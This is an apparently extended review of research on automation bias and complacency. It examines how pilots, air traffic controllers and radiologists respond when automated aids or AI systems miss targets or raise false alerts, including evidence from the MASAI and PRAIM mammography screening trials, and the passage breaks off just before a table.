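In all of these experiments, people had other tasks besides checking the aid. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how much that matters. Forty people each completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. They handled the steering and fuel themselves while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low. For the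 others, it alternated between high and low every 10 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

Boredom is therefore not a good explanation, since watching for malfunctions with nothing else to do is surely duller. People seem to have shifted their attention away from the gauges when they had something else to do and the routine behaved predictably. The low-prevalence effect may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the constant group included people whose routine failed often. A steady aid appears to make people less watchful even if it is not especially good.

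Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from the failures that people missed. Misses alone can't prove complacency, because a person who is also operating a joystick and managing fuel may be dividing their attention sensibly. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to work out in advance what a person should look at, then record what they do look at.

### The attention-based account

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a general explanation based on attention. In their account, a person's readiness to rely on a machine depends partly on the person and partly on how reliable and consistent the machine has been. When other tasks compete for attention, this readiness leads the person to give less attention to information that would confirm or contradict the machine's output. They may leave some of that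 information unopened, or look at it without taking it in.

Either way, the person now knows less about the real state of the system. As long as the machine is right, saving the effort seems harmless, so the person does it again next time. Manzey and colleagues compare this loop to "learned carelessness". A failure that the person notices has the opposite effect, and they expected a single failure to change behaviour more than a run of successes does. An unnoticed failure leads to an omission error if the machine gave no alert, or a commission error if its output was wrong.

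Looking without seeing is the most surprising part of this account and the hardest to demonstrate. Manzey and colleagues tried to demonstrate it with 56 engineering students, who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Whenever a fault occurred, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a fourth group worked without one. Readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the researchers had a record of every reading each student opened. They had also worked out which readings were necessary to verify each diagnosis, a norm that the 1993 experiment lacked.

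The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of the 18 students who accepted it had skipped at least one necessary reading, as a complacent person would. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed and followed the aid anyway.

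The students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had with the earlier faults, while the 11 who missed it spent about as long as usual. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the 11 had kept clicking through the readings, as their training required, without really processing them. It seemed unlikely that they had failed to understand the readings, because the students had trained for hours and passed a test on the faults, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

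The timing evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who spots a contradiction will stop to examine it. The longer times show that those students noticed something, but not why the others didn't. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that the data were inconclusive and ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. Students who had opened the readings but could not report the contradiction had failed to notice it, while those who could report it but had still followed the aid had knowingly discounted it.

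The second experiment pointed to three sources of commission errors: incomplete checking, looking without seeing, and discounting. The first two fit the attention-based account well. Discounting fits it less well, because the person has taken in the contradictory reading and chosen to believe the machine instead. Attention seems to explain a good part of automation bias, but probably not all of it.

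The size of that part is unclear. Eleven of 18 is 61%, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 80%. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, Manzey and other colleagues had found that most people who followed wrong advice had not checked it fully. However, Manzey and colleagues cite some support for looking without seeing among pilots. In a simulator study, pilots looked at the display showing their flight-management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

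Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found a reason to distinguish complacency from automation bias. Their participants ran a simulated environmental control system with an aid that was right for several trials in a row. The aid then gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. Both failures made participants slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

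This fits Skitka's results, in which people followed 65% of the wrong instructions but missed only 41% of the unannounced events. When advice is missing, people may still look for the answer, whereas wrong advice gives them one to accept. The two experiments aren't quite the same, though. Someone already dealing with a fault may well notice that the usual advice hasn't come, but when a monitor fails to announce an event, nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

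*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports an experiment on conflict detection, the part of a controller's job that involves judging whether two aircraft will come too close. Twenty-four people made 2,400 such judgments each, some unaided and some with advice that was 90% reliable. The researchers fitted a mathematical model in which evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately until one reaches a threshold and triggers the decision. In their account, advice slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer but doesn't supply an answer, so the person still has to look at the aircraft before deciding.

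A person like this leans towards the machine but still weighs the evidence, unlike someone who has stopped paying attention. The two accounts may describe different situations. People in this experiment made one decision at a time, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when people had only one task. A controller with a dozen aircraft on the screen is more like the people who also had to steer and manage fuel.

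### False alerts and the "cry wolf" effect

People can also trust a detector too little. If most alerts turn out to be false, people may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, even when it is real. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect, and it is more likely when targets are rare.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a flight-like tracking task while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. They complied with the alert less often as it became more prone to false alarms. Their tracking improved at the same time, presumably because they were interrupted less, so ignoring a poor alert was partly a sensible use of their attention. Research on the question continues. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) uses a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to examine how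 the kind of error an aid tends to make affects people's trust in it and dependence on it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board studied 11 accidents between December 2002 and February 2006 and expressed "serious concern" about how effective air traffic controllers' alerts were, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2006), a report in the aviation trade press. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, then had incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts, so its managers asked for a study of what controllers do when an alert appears.

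*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) matched radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts. A conflict alert appears when the computer projects that two aircraft will soon be closer than the rules allow. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% of those at facilities nearer to airports.

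These figures are less alarming given when the controllers acted. When they did respond, they had done so before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the alerts were so brief that the controller must already have dealt with the problem, or it had resolved itself. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning they were correct by the computer's rules but gave the controller no useful information.

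They warned that so many useless alerts could desensitise controllers. Their data don't show that this had happened, and most of the missing responses have a more benign explanation. But finding no operational errors among the roughly 300 unanswered alerts in the sample doesn't rule out rare ones, since that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones, which is known as the cry wolf effect. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. They found no evidence that facilities with more false alerts had more missing or late responses to true alerts, or more aircraft that came too close. They too found that controllers often acted before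 the alert.

The two percentages differ largely because they measure different things. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of alerts in air traffic control, distinguishes false alarms, which have no justification, from nuisance alerts, which are correct under the system's settings but continue after the controller has acted.

The field evidence against a cry wolf effect is encouraging but limited. A comparison of five facilities has only five data points, and the facilities differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. If false alerts were common at all five, the study couldn't show how controllers behave when false alerts are rare. The two American studies may also overlap, since both used data from five en-route facilities and Wickens commented on the FAA analysis.

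Still, controllers could plausibly resist an effect that student pilots showed, because they watch the traffic continuously and often notice a conflict before the computer flags it. An alert is a backup to their own search. The student pilots were busy with the tracking task, so they relied more on the alerts to search for them. If this is right, the controllers' results shouldn't reassure anyone about checkers who see only what a detector flags.

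False alerts can also do harm even when no controller ignores an alert. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports in a working paper that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic service providers to switch off their safety systems completely, so their controllers no longer receive true alerts either.

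## What do radiologists do when the AI is wrong?

Radiologists, like air traffic controllers, can look at the whole scene themselves, so they can catch targets the detector misses. In experiments, though, when an AI fails to mark a cancer, radiologists are less likely to find it than when they work without the AI. False marks have a less consistent effect. They tend to mislead inexperienced radiologists, while experienced ones often dismiss them.

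### Cancers that the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten people who read mammograms for the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. Half had at least 14 years' experience. They first read 60 cases without AI while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI system, which marked every region it scored 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100.

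The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. It marked the cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. It marked healthy tissue in 14 normal cases and left the other six unmarked. Pathology results or three years of follow-up established which cases had cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of these cancers alone and only five or six with the AI. The reported p-value of 0.002 is the lowest possible for the researchers' statistical test with ten readers, so sensitivity apparently fell for all of them. The same people read the same images both times, so differences in reader skill or image difficulty can't explain the fall.

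In the 14 cases where the AI wrongly flagged a healthy woman, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. If they had simply followed the AI, they would have recalled more of these women. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, a trade-press article, concludes that the radiologists handled false flags well and maintained good specificity. That is too generous, because they still recalled about 61% of these women. They had recalled 79% without AI, so these mammograms clearly looked suspicious to people too.

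The low threshold may explain why false marks made readers less likely to recall patients. A reader who sees a mark scored 10 or 35 out of 100 can tell that the AI detected something but did not rate it as very suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal case with two marks scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read the case without the AI, and only two did so with it. If readers took the low scores as reassurance, they were following the AI, and it happened to lead them to the right answer.

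### The fixed order of the two rounds

All ten readers worked without AI first and with AI second, so anything else that changed between the rounds could have contributed to the results. Memory is an unlikely explanation for the missed cancers, because remembering a case should make its cancer easier to find. A change in how willing readers were to recall women for further tests is harder to rule out. In the second round, they recalled fewer women with missed cancers and fewer healthy women with false marks. A stricter threshold for recall would produce both changes even if the AI had no effect.

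In a rough calculation using signal detection theory, if the whole improvement on the falsely flagged cases came from a stricter criterion, the same shift would have reduced sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. The remaining drop, from 51% to 39%, would be the effect of the missing AI marks. This calculation is deliberately sceptical, since the AI may itself have made readers stricter. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have separated the two explanations.

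### What the eye tracker recorded

When readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. When they looked at cases that the AI had falsely flagged, their individual fixations became shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, according to Taib and colleagues' conference abstract. Hall quotes their journal article as describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. AuntMinnie's news report wrongly attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers. Correct AI output did not change how readers fixated.

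Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers searched less and therefore missed tumours. But the difference is small, amounting to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Missing a tumour could also cause the lower rate, because readers who notice a tumour stop to examine it and so make more fixations. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, goes too far in writing that the eye-tracking explained the mechanism.

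In an earlier experiment, radiologists using AI also searched more narrowly, and they performed better. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure of accuracy is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either of these two increases could be due to chance.

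With the AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it, and the radiologists looked at the tumour for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their gaze did not reach the tumour any sooner. Their total reading time barely changed, so they apparently spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search.

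Radiologists who look less at tissue the AI has not marked work more efficiently as long as the AI marks the right places, but they are more likely to miss a tumour that it leaves unmarked. The results of Gommers and Taib are therefore compatible. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all the AI's output, whether right or wrong, while the large fall in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues found comes only from cases in which the AI missed a cancer.

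AI marks can widen a reader's search. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who saw boxes around possible lesions found the lesions sooner, but also looked at more of the lungs and took longer overall. Readers in Taib's experiment also took longer when there were more marks to check, with a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

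### Wrong ratings for the whole mammogram

The best-known earlier experiment tested a different kind of output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with BI-RADS, a standard set of categories from normal to highly suspicious. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

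| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't isolate the harm from wrong advice, although they look far worse than Taib's. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, and each saw correct suggestions on some mammograms and wrong ones on others. The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers therefore includes the help from correct suggestions, the harm from wrong ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two groups of mammograms.

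If an inexperienced radiologist would rate 60% of the mammograms in both groups correctly without help, the correct suggestions raise accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the wrong ones lower it by about 40. But if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder, and the same radiologist would rate only 40% of those correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lower accuracy by about 20 points. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, credits the experiment with strong internal validity because it compared each reader with themselves. This comparison controls for differences between readers but not between mammograms.

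Even so, wrong suggestions almost certainly made radiologists less accurate. Radiologists who rated about 80% of one group correctly with help are very unlikely to have rated only 20% of the other correctly without any, unless the second group was extraordinarily difficult. Inexperienced radiologists also followed the AI more than the others did when it suggested a category that was too high, which is further evidence that the suggestions affected the ratings. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' scale of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

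### Decisions that people switched

The two-step order, in which people give their own judgment before they see the AI's output, measures the effect of wrong advice more directly. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used it with 94 radiographers, 54 of them students. Each participant judged three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand from a pool of 21. For each image, they first said whether they saw an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI and could change their answer. Finally, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence, and could change their answer again.

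The AI had done well on its developers' test images, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 clinical examinations. A program that always answered "normal" would also have been right on 12, because 12 of the examinations showed no abnormality.

The feedback improved participants' accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students read abnormal images. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the experiment even though nobody told them the right answers, so they had evidently seen enough on the X-rays to doubt it. They were probably more alert than a clinician would be, because the researchers repeatedly asked whether the AI had changed their minds.

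*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a similar comparison in pathology. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but the experiment found an automation bias rate of 7%, which counts cases where wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is not directly comparable with Dratsch's figures, which also include errors that radiologists would have made alone.

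### False marks on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists check 20 scans for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. The radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart. In the first session, they read one set of scans with a commercial AI system and the other without it, and in the second session they swapped. This design avoided both the fixed order of Taib's experiment and the missing baseline of Dratsch's. The AI had made at least one false mark on ten of the scans and only correct marks on the other ten.

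The radiologists rated each section of artery from 1 (an aneurysm is certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present). The table compares their ratings and recommendations for the ten places that the AI wrongly marked, with and without the mark, and also gives the share of real aneurysms they found. Each group had three radiologists, so there were 30 ratings per group.

| Radiologists | Falsely marked places rated "certainly not present", without AI → with AI | MRI follow-ups recommended for those places | Real aneurysms found |
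|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with under a year in neuroradiology | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 69% → 100% |
| Certified radiologists | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 97% → 97% |
| Certified neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 94% → 97% |

The false marks clearly influenced the residents. The changes in the other two groups were small enough to be due to chance, but three people per group is too few to show that experienced radiologists are unaffected.

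The residents' willingness to believe the AI also helped them. They found every aneurysm with it, which added 11 detections across the three residents' readings. They also recommended 12 more MRI scans for places where there was no aneurysm. In practice, where true marks are much rarer, the trade-off would probably be less favorable than it seems here. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine of the AI's positive results is correct. If the residents reacted to each mark as they did in the experiment, they would then request roughly ten additional MRI scans for every additional aneurysm they found.

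The experiment did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. The readers' comments give some cause for concern, since many trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. The readers also worked faster with the software, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179.

### Why some false alerts are followed and others dismissed

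The kind of output matters partly because some kinds take more work to check than others. A radiologist can check a mark by examining one spot. To check a suggested BI-RADS category, they have to reassess the mammogram from the beginning. The lack of a mark takes the most effort to check, because they have to search the whole breast as if the AI weren't there. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI support helps more in some tasks than in others, but notes that nobody has tested it directly.

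Ease of checking doesn't fully explain whether people catch a machine's errors, because they also need attention to spare for the check. Skitka's students could check each instruction by glancing at a gauge, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. They were also busy tracking a target with a joystick, whereas the radiologists in these experiments had no other task.

Checking the AI's marks also has to be easy for the person doing it. The false marks in the aneurysm experiment were on loops in arteries, small branches and the funnel-shaped widenings where some branches begin, all of which can resemble an aneurysm. A neuroradiologist has seen many of these, but a resident may not be able to tell them from aneurysms however long they look, so believing the AI may be a reasonable response. Consistent with this, the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were less confident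 in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

Experience reduces the risk from false AI output but does not remove it. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists still miscategorised more than half of the mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment on heatmaps and reading order in which senior readers also made biased decisions. Experience seems to offer less protection when the AI fails to mark a cancer, because it doesn't help readers who don't look at that area. The readers in Taib's experiment were mostly veterans, but their sensitivity on the unmarked cancers still fell by almost half.

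Readers' earlier experience with an AI may also affect how they respond when it is wrong. The radiologists in Dratsch's study began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues first showed their readers five correctly marked aneurysms to build trust. The readers in Taib's experiment saw false marks on 14 of the 20 normal cases, which could have taught them to discount marks in general.

It is less clear whether people treat a machine's mistakes differently from a colleague's. Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI replaced the first reader in some cases, and the odds of the second reader overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The second readers may have distrusted the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot.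 In another experiment, which Sánchez describes, physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the AI's mistakes in the mammogram study were easier to spot, although the tasks were different.

Some radiologists might act on a false alert without believing it. Two of the readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Experiments probably underestimate how often this happens, because they involve no real patients and no risk of being sued. These follow-ups are commission errors in that a wrong alert leads to action, but better training in reading scans would not prevent them.

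Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because human readers may dismiss false marks. They add that the number of marks should not increase, since more marks meant longer readings. Lowering the threshold alone, which was already at 10 out of 100, would reduce missed cancers but add marks. Readers who get used to dismissing marks may also dismiss correct ones. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the people who settled disagreements between readers overruled the AI on some women who were later found to have cancer, and in around half of those cases the AI had marked the right place.

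### The effect of planting so many errors

All of these experiments used far more targets and AI errors than a clinic would see. In Taib's experiment, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, giving it a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 30%. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of the 40 AI suggestions incorrect, and half of the scans in the aneurysm experiment had a false mark. Researchers have little choice, because if an AI misses one cancer in every 2,000 women screened, an experiment with a natural mix of cases would need 28,000 mammograms to include 14 missed cancers.

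The artificial conditions of these experiments can bias the results in either direction. People who often see an AI fail probably become warier of it, so the experiments may underestimate how much radiologists rely on an AI that has been right for months. Two-thirds of Taib's cases were cancers, and people search more thoroughly when targets are common, so misses may also be more frequent in practice. On the other hand, the readers had little experience with the AI, and nobody's health depended on their answers. They might take more care over an unmarked mammogram in the clinic.

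The fall from 71% to 39%, even if exactly right, applies only to cancers that the AI misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, an AI with a sensitivity of 90% misses five of the 50 cancers. Radiologists would find an average of 3.6 of those five without the AI and two with it, a loss of about 1.6 cancers. The AI marks the other 45, and if its marks raised the radiologists' sensitivity on those by just four percentage points, the programme would find more cancers overall. Trials in working screening programmes can measure the net effect directly, because the AI makes errors there at its natural rate.

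## Do the same errors appear in working screening programmes?

Radiologists in screening programmes find more breast cancers with modern AI than without it, and recall about as many healthy women. Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that American clinics adopted in the 2000s, brought no such benefit. Neither result shows whether radiologists miss more of the cancers that the machine fails to mark, because those cancers are a small part of the total.

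### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is pattern-recognition software that marks suspicious areas on an image. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998. Few radiologists used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for mammograms read with it. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. It eventually cost over $400 million a year.

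Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) analysed 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD was introduced and 4.20 after. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the cancers were in women screened with CAD, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

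The results started a fierce argument. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a study by Gromet in which CAD helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women, one radiologist with CAD found almost as many cancers as two radiologists without it. A larger American analysis, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006. At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell by only half a percentage point and sensitivity did not change.

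Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it from 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more experience with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked under both conditions, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%).

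### Poor software or changed reading?

The simplest explanation for these results is poor software. Lehman estimated that CAD produced 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every extra cancer it could help a radiologist find. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. With so many false marks, accepting even a few percent would noticeably increase recalls, as happened at Fenton's seven facilities.

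False marks don't explain why radiologists would miss cancers, though. A radiologist who ignores every mark should do as well as one without the software. The FDA required radiologists to read each mammogram before they saw the marks, and not to drop their own findings because CAD hadn't marked them. If they had all followed those rules, CAD could only have added to the cancers they found. The lower sensitivity in Lehman's comparison therefore suggests that some radiologists had begun to leave part of the search to the software, although they may instead have used CAD on harder mammograms.

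Alberdi and colleagues (2004) had already found signs of this in an experiment. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with CAD output. Half the sets showed cancer, and CAD was wrong on an unusually large share of those cancers. A separate group of 19 readers judged the same mammograms without CAD. The readers with CAD found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers CAD had missed. The two groups may have differed in skill, but Taib's recent experiment produced a similar result with the same people in both conditions. In a reader study by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were also less likely to call a visible tumour abnormal if CAD had not marked it, although such tumours may be harder to recognise.

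Poor software and changed reading probably both contributed. Fenton's evidence for extra false alarms is stronger than Lehman's evidence for lost sensitivity, which appeared only in a subgroup, with a confidence interval that ran from a very large effect to almost none. Fenton's estimate of sensitivity also pointed the other way. Pesapane blames the way radiologists evaluated CAD, deployed it and read alongside it. That is plausible, but the national figures can't show how much each factor mattered.

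### The Swedish MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7% of the total.

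The radiologists saw the score from the start, in the worklist and on the monitor with the images. The software could also mark suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of the reading. The software also labelled roughly the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

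The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the interval cancer count from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
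|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms barely changed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report an interval cancer rate 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't establish a decrease, despite Lund University's headline "Fewer missed cancer cases".

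Gommers and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. They calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. Most of the gain therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to find, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other.

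This is probably because most of the extra cancers would not have been detected during the follow-up period without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts than the group screened without AI. The next screening round should give a clearer answer, because if AI found cancers earlier, fewer should appear in the AI group then.

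The trial's designers meant the scores to influence the radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the scores showed radiologists how common cancer was among similar examinations. They expected this to make radiologists less willing to recall low-risk women and more willing to recall high-risk women. An ideal checker in signal detection theory would do the same, provided that the scores did not also shorten the search.

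### The German PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software for viewing mammograms labelled 57% of the examinations "normal" in the worklist, before the radiologist opened them. For the others, it showed no AI result at first. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had classified as highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

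Two radiologists still read every examination independently, and each could choose whether to use the AI program. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them used it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

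Radiologists saw the safety-net alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their decision in 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many of the women with rejected alerts had cancer.

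The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use AI. Some read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI program and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the AI's label and for which radiologists had read the examination, giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. This correction is less reliable than randomisation, but the result points in the same direction as MASAI's.

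PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations labelled "normal" and 67 seconds on the others, but the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group. Examinations with nothing suspicious are probably quicker to read anyway, so it is unclear how much time the label saved.

### Omission errors behind a better total

Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged false-positive rate that MASAI showed no sign of harmful automation bias, but that rate is evidence only about commission errors. Radiologists also do not appear to have simply obeyed the software, since they recalled only 39% of the women with the highest-risk label, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

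Omission errors would mostly affect cancers with low scores. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it. Of the 244, 36 were in examinations scored 1 to 9. If the reassuring scores had done as much harm as the missing marks in Taib's experiment, where sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, radiologists would have found about 66 cancers in these examinations had they not seen the scores. The AI group's lead of 41 cancers already includes this hypothetical loss of 30.

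A loss that large is unlikely. Lång and colleagues report that when earlier studies ran the same version of the software on mammograms that radiologists had read without it, 10% to 13% of the cancers found at screening scored below 10. At that rate, about 20 to 26 of the 203 cancers in the control group would have scored below 10, fewer than the 36 such cancers found with AI. This comparison is rough, partly because fewer women than planned received the top score in MASAI, which pushed more cancers into the lower groups. It is also weak evidence about the lowest scores, because 30 of the 36 cancers scored 8 or 9, where the software could still mark the tumour, and only six scored 7 or lower.

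PRAIM allows a more direct comparison, because the AI software also labelled the control group's examinations without showing radiologists the labels. The table gives the unadjusted results for examinations that the software labelled normal.

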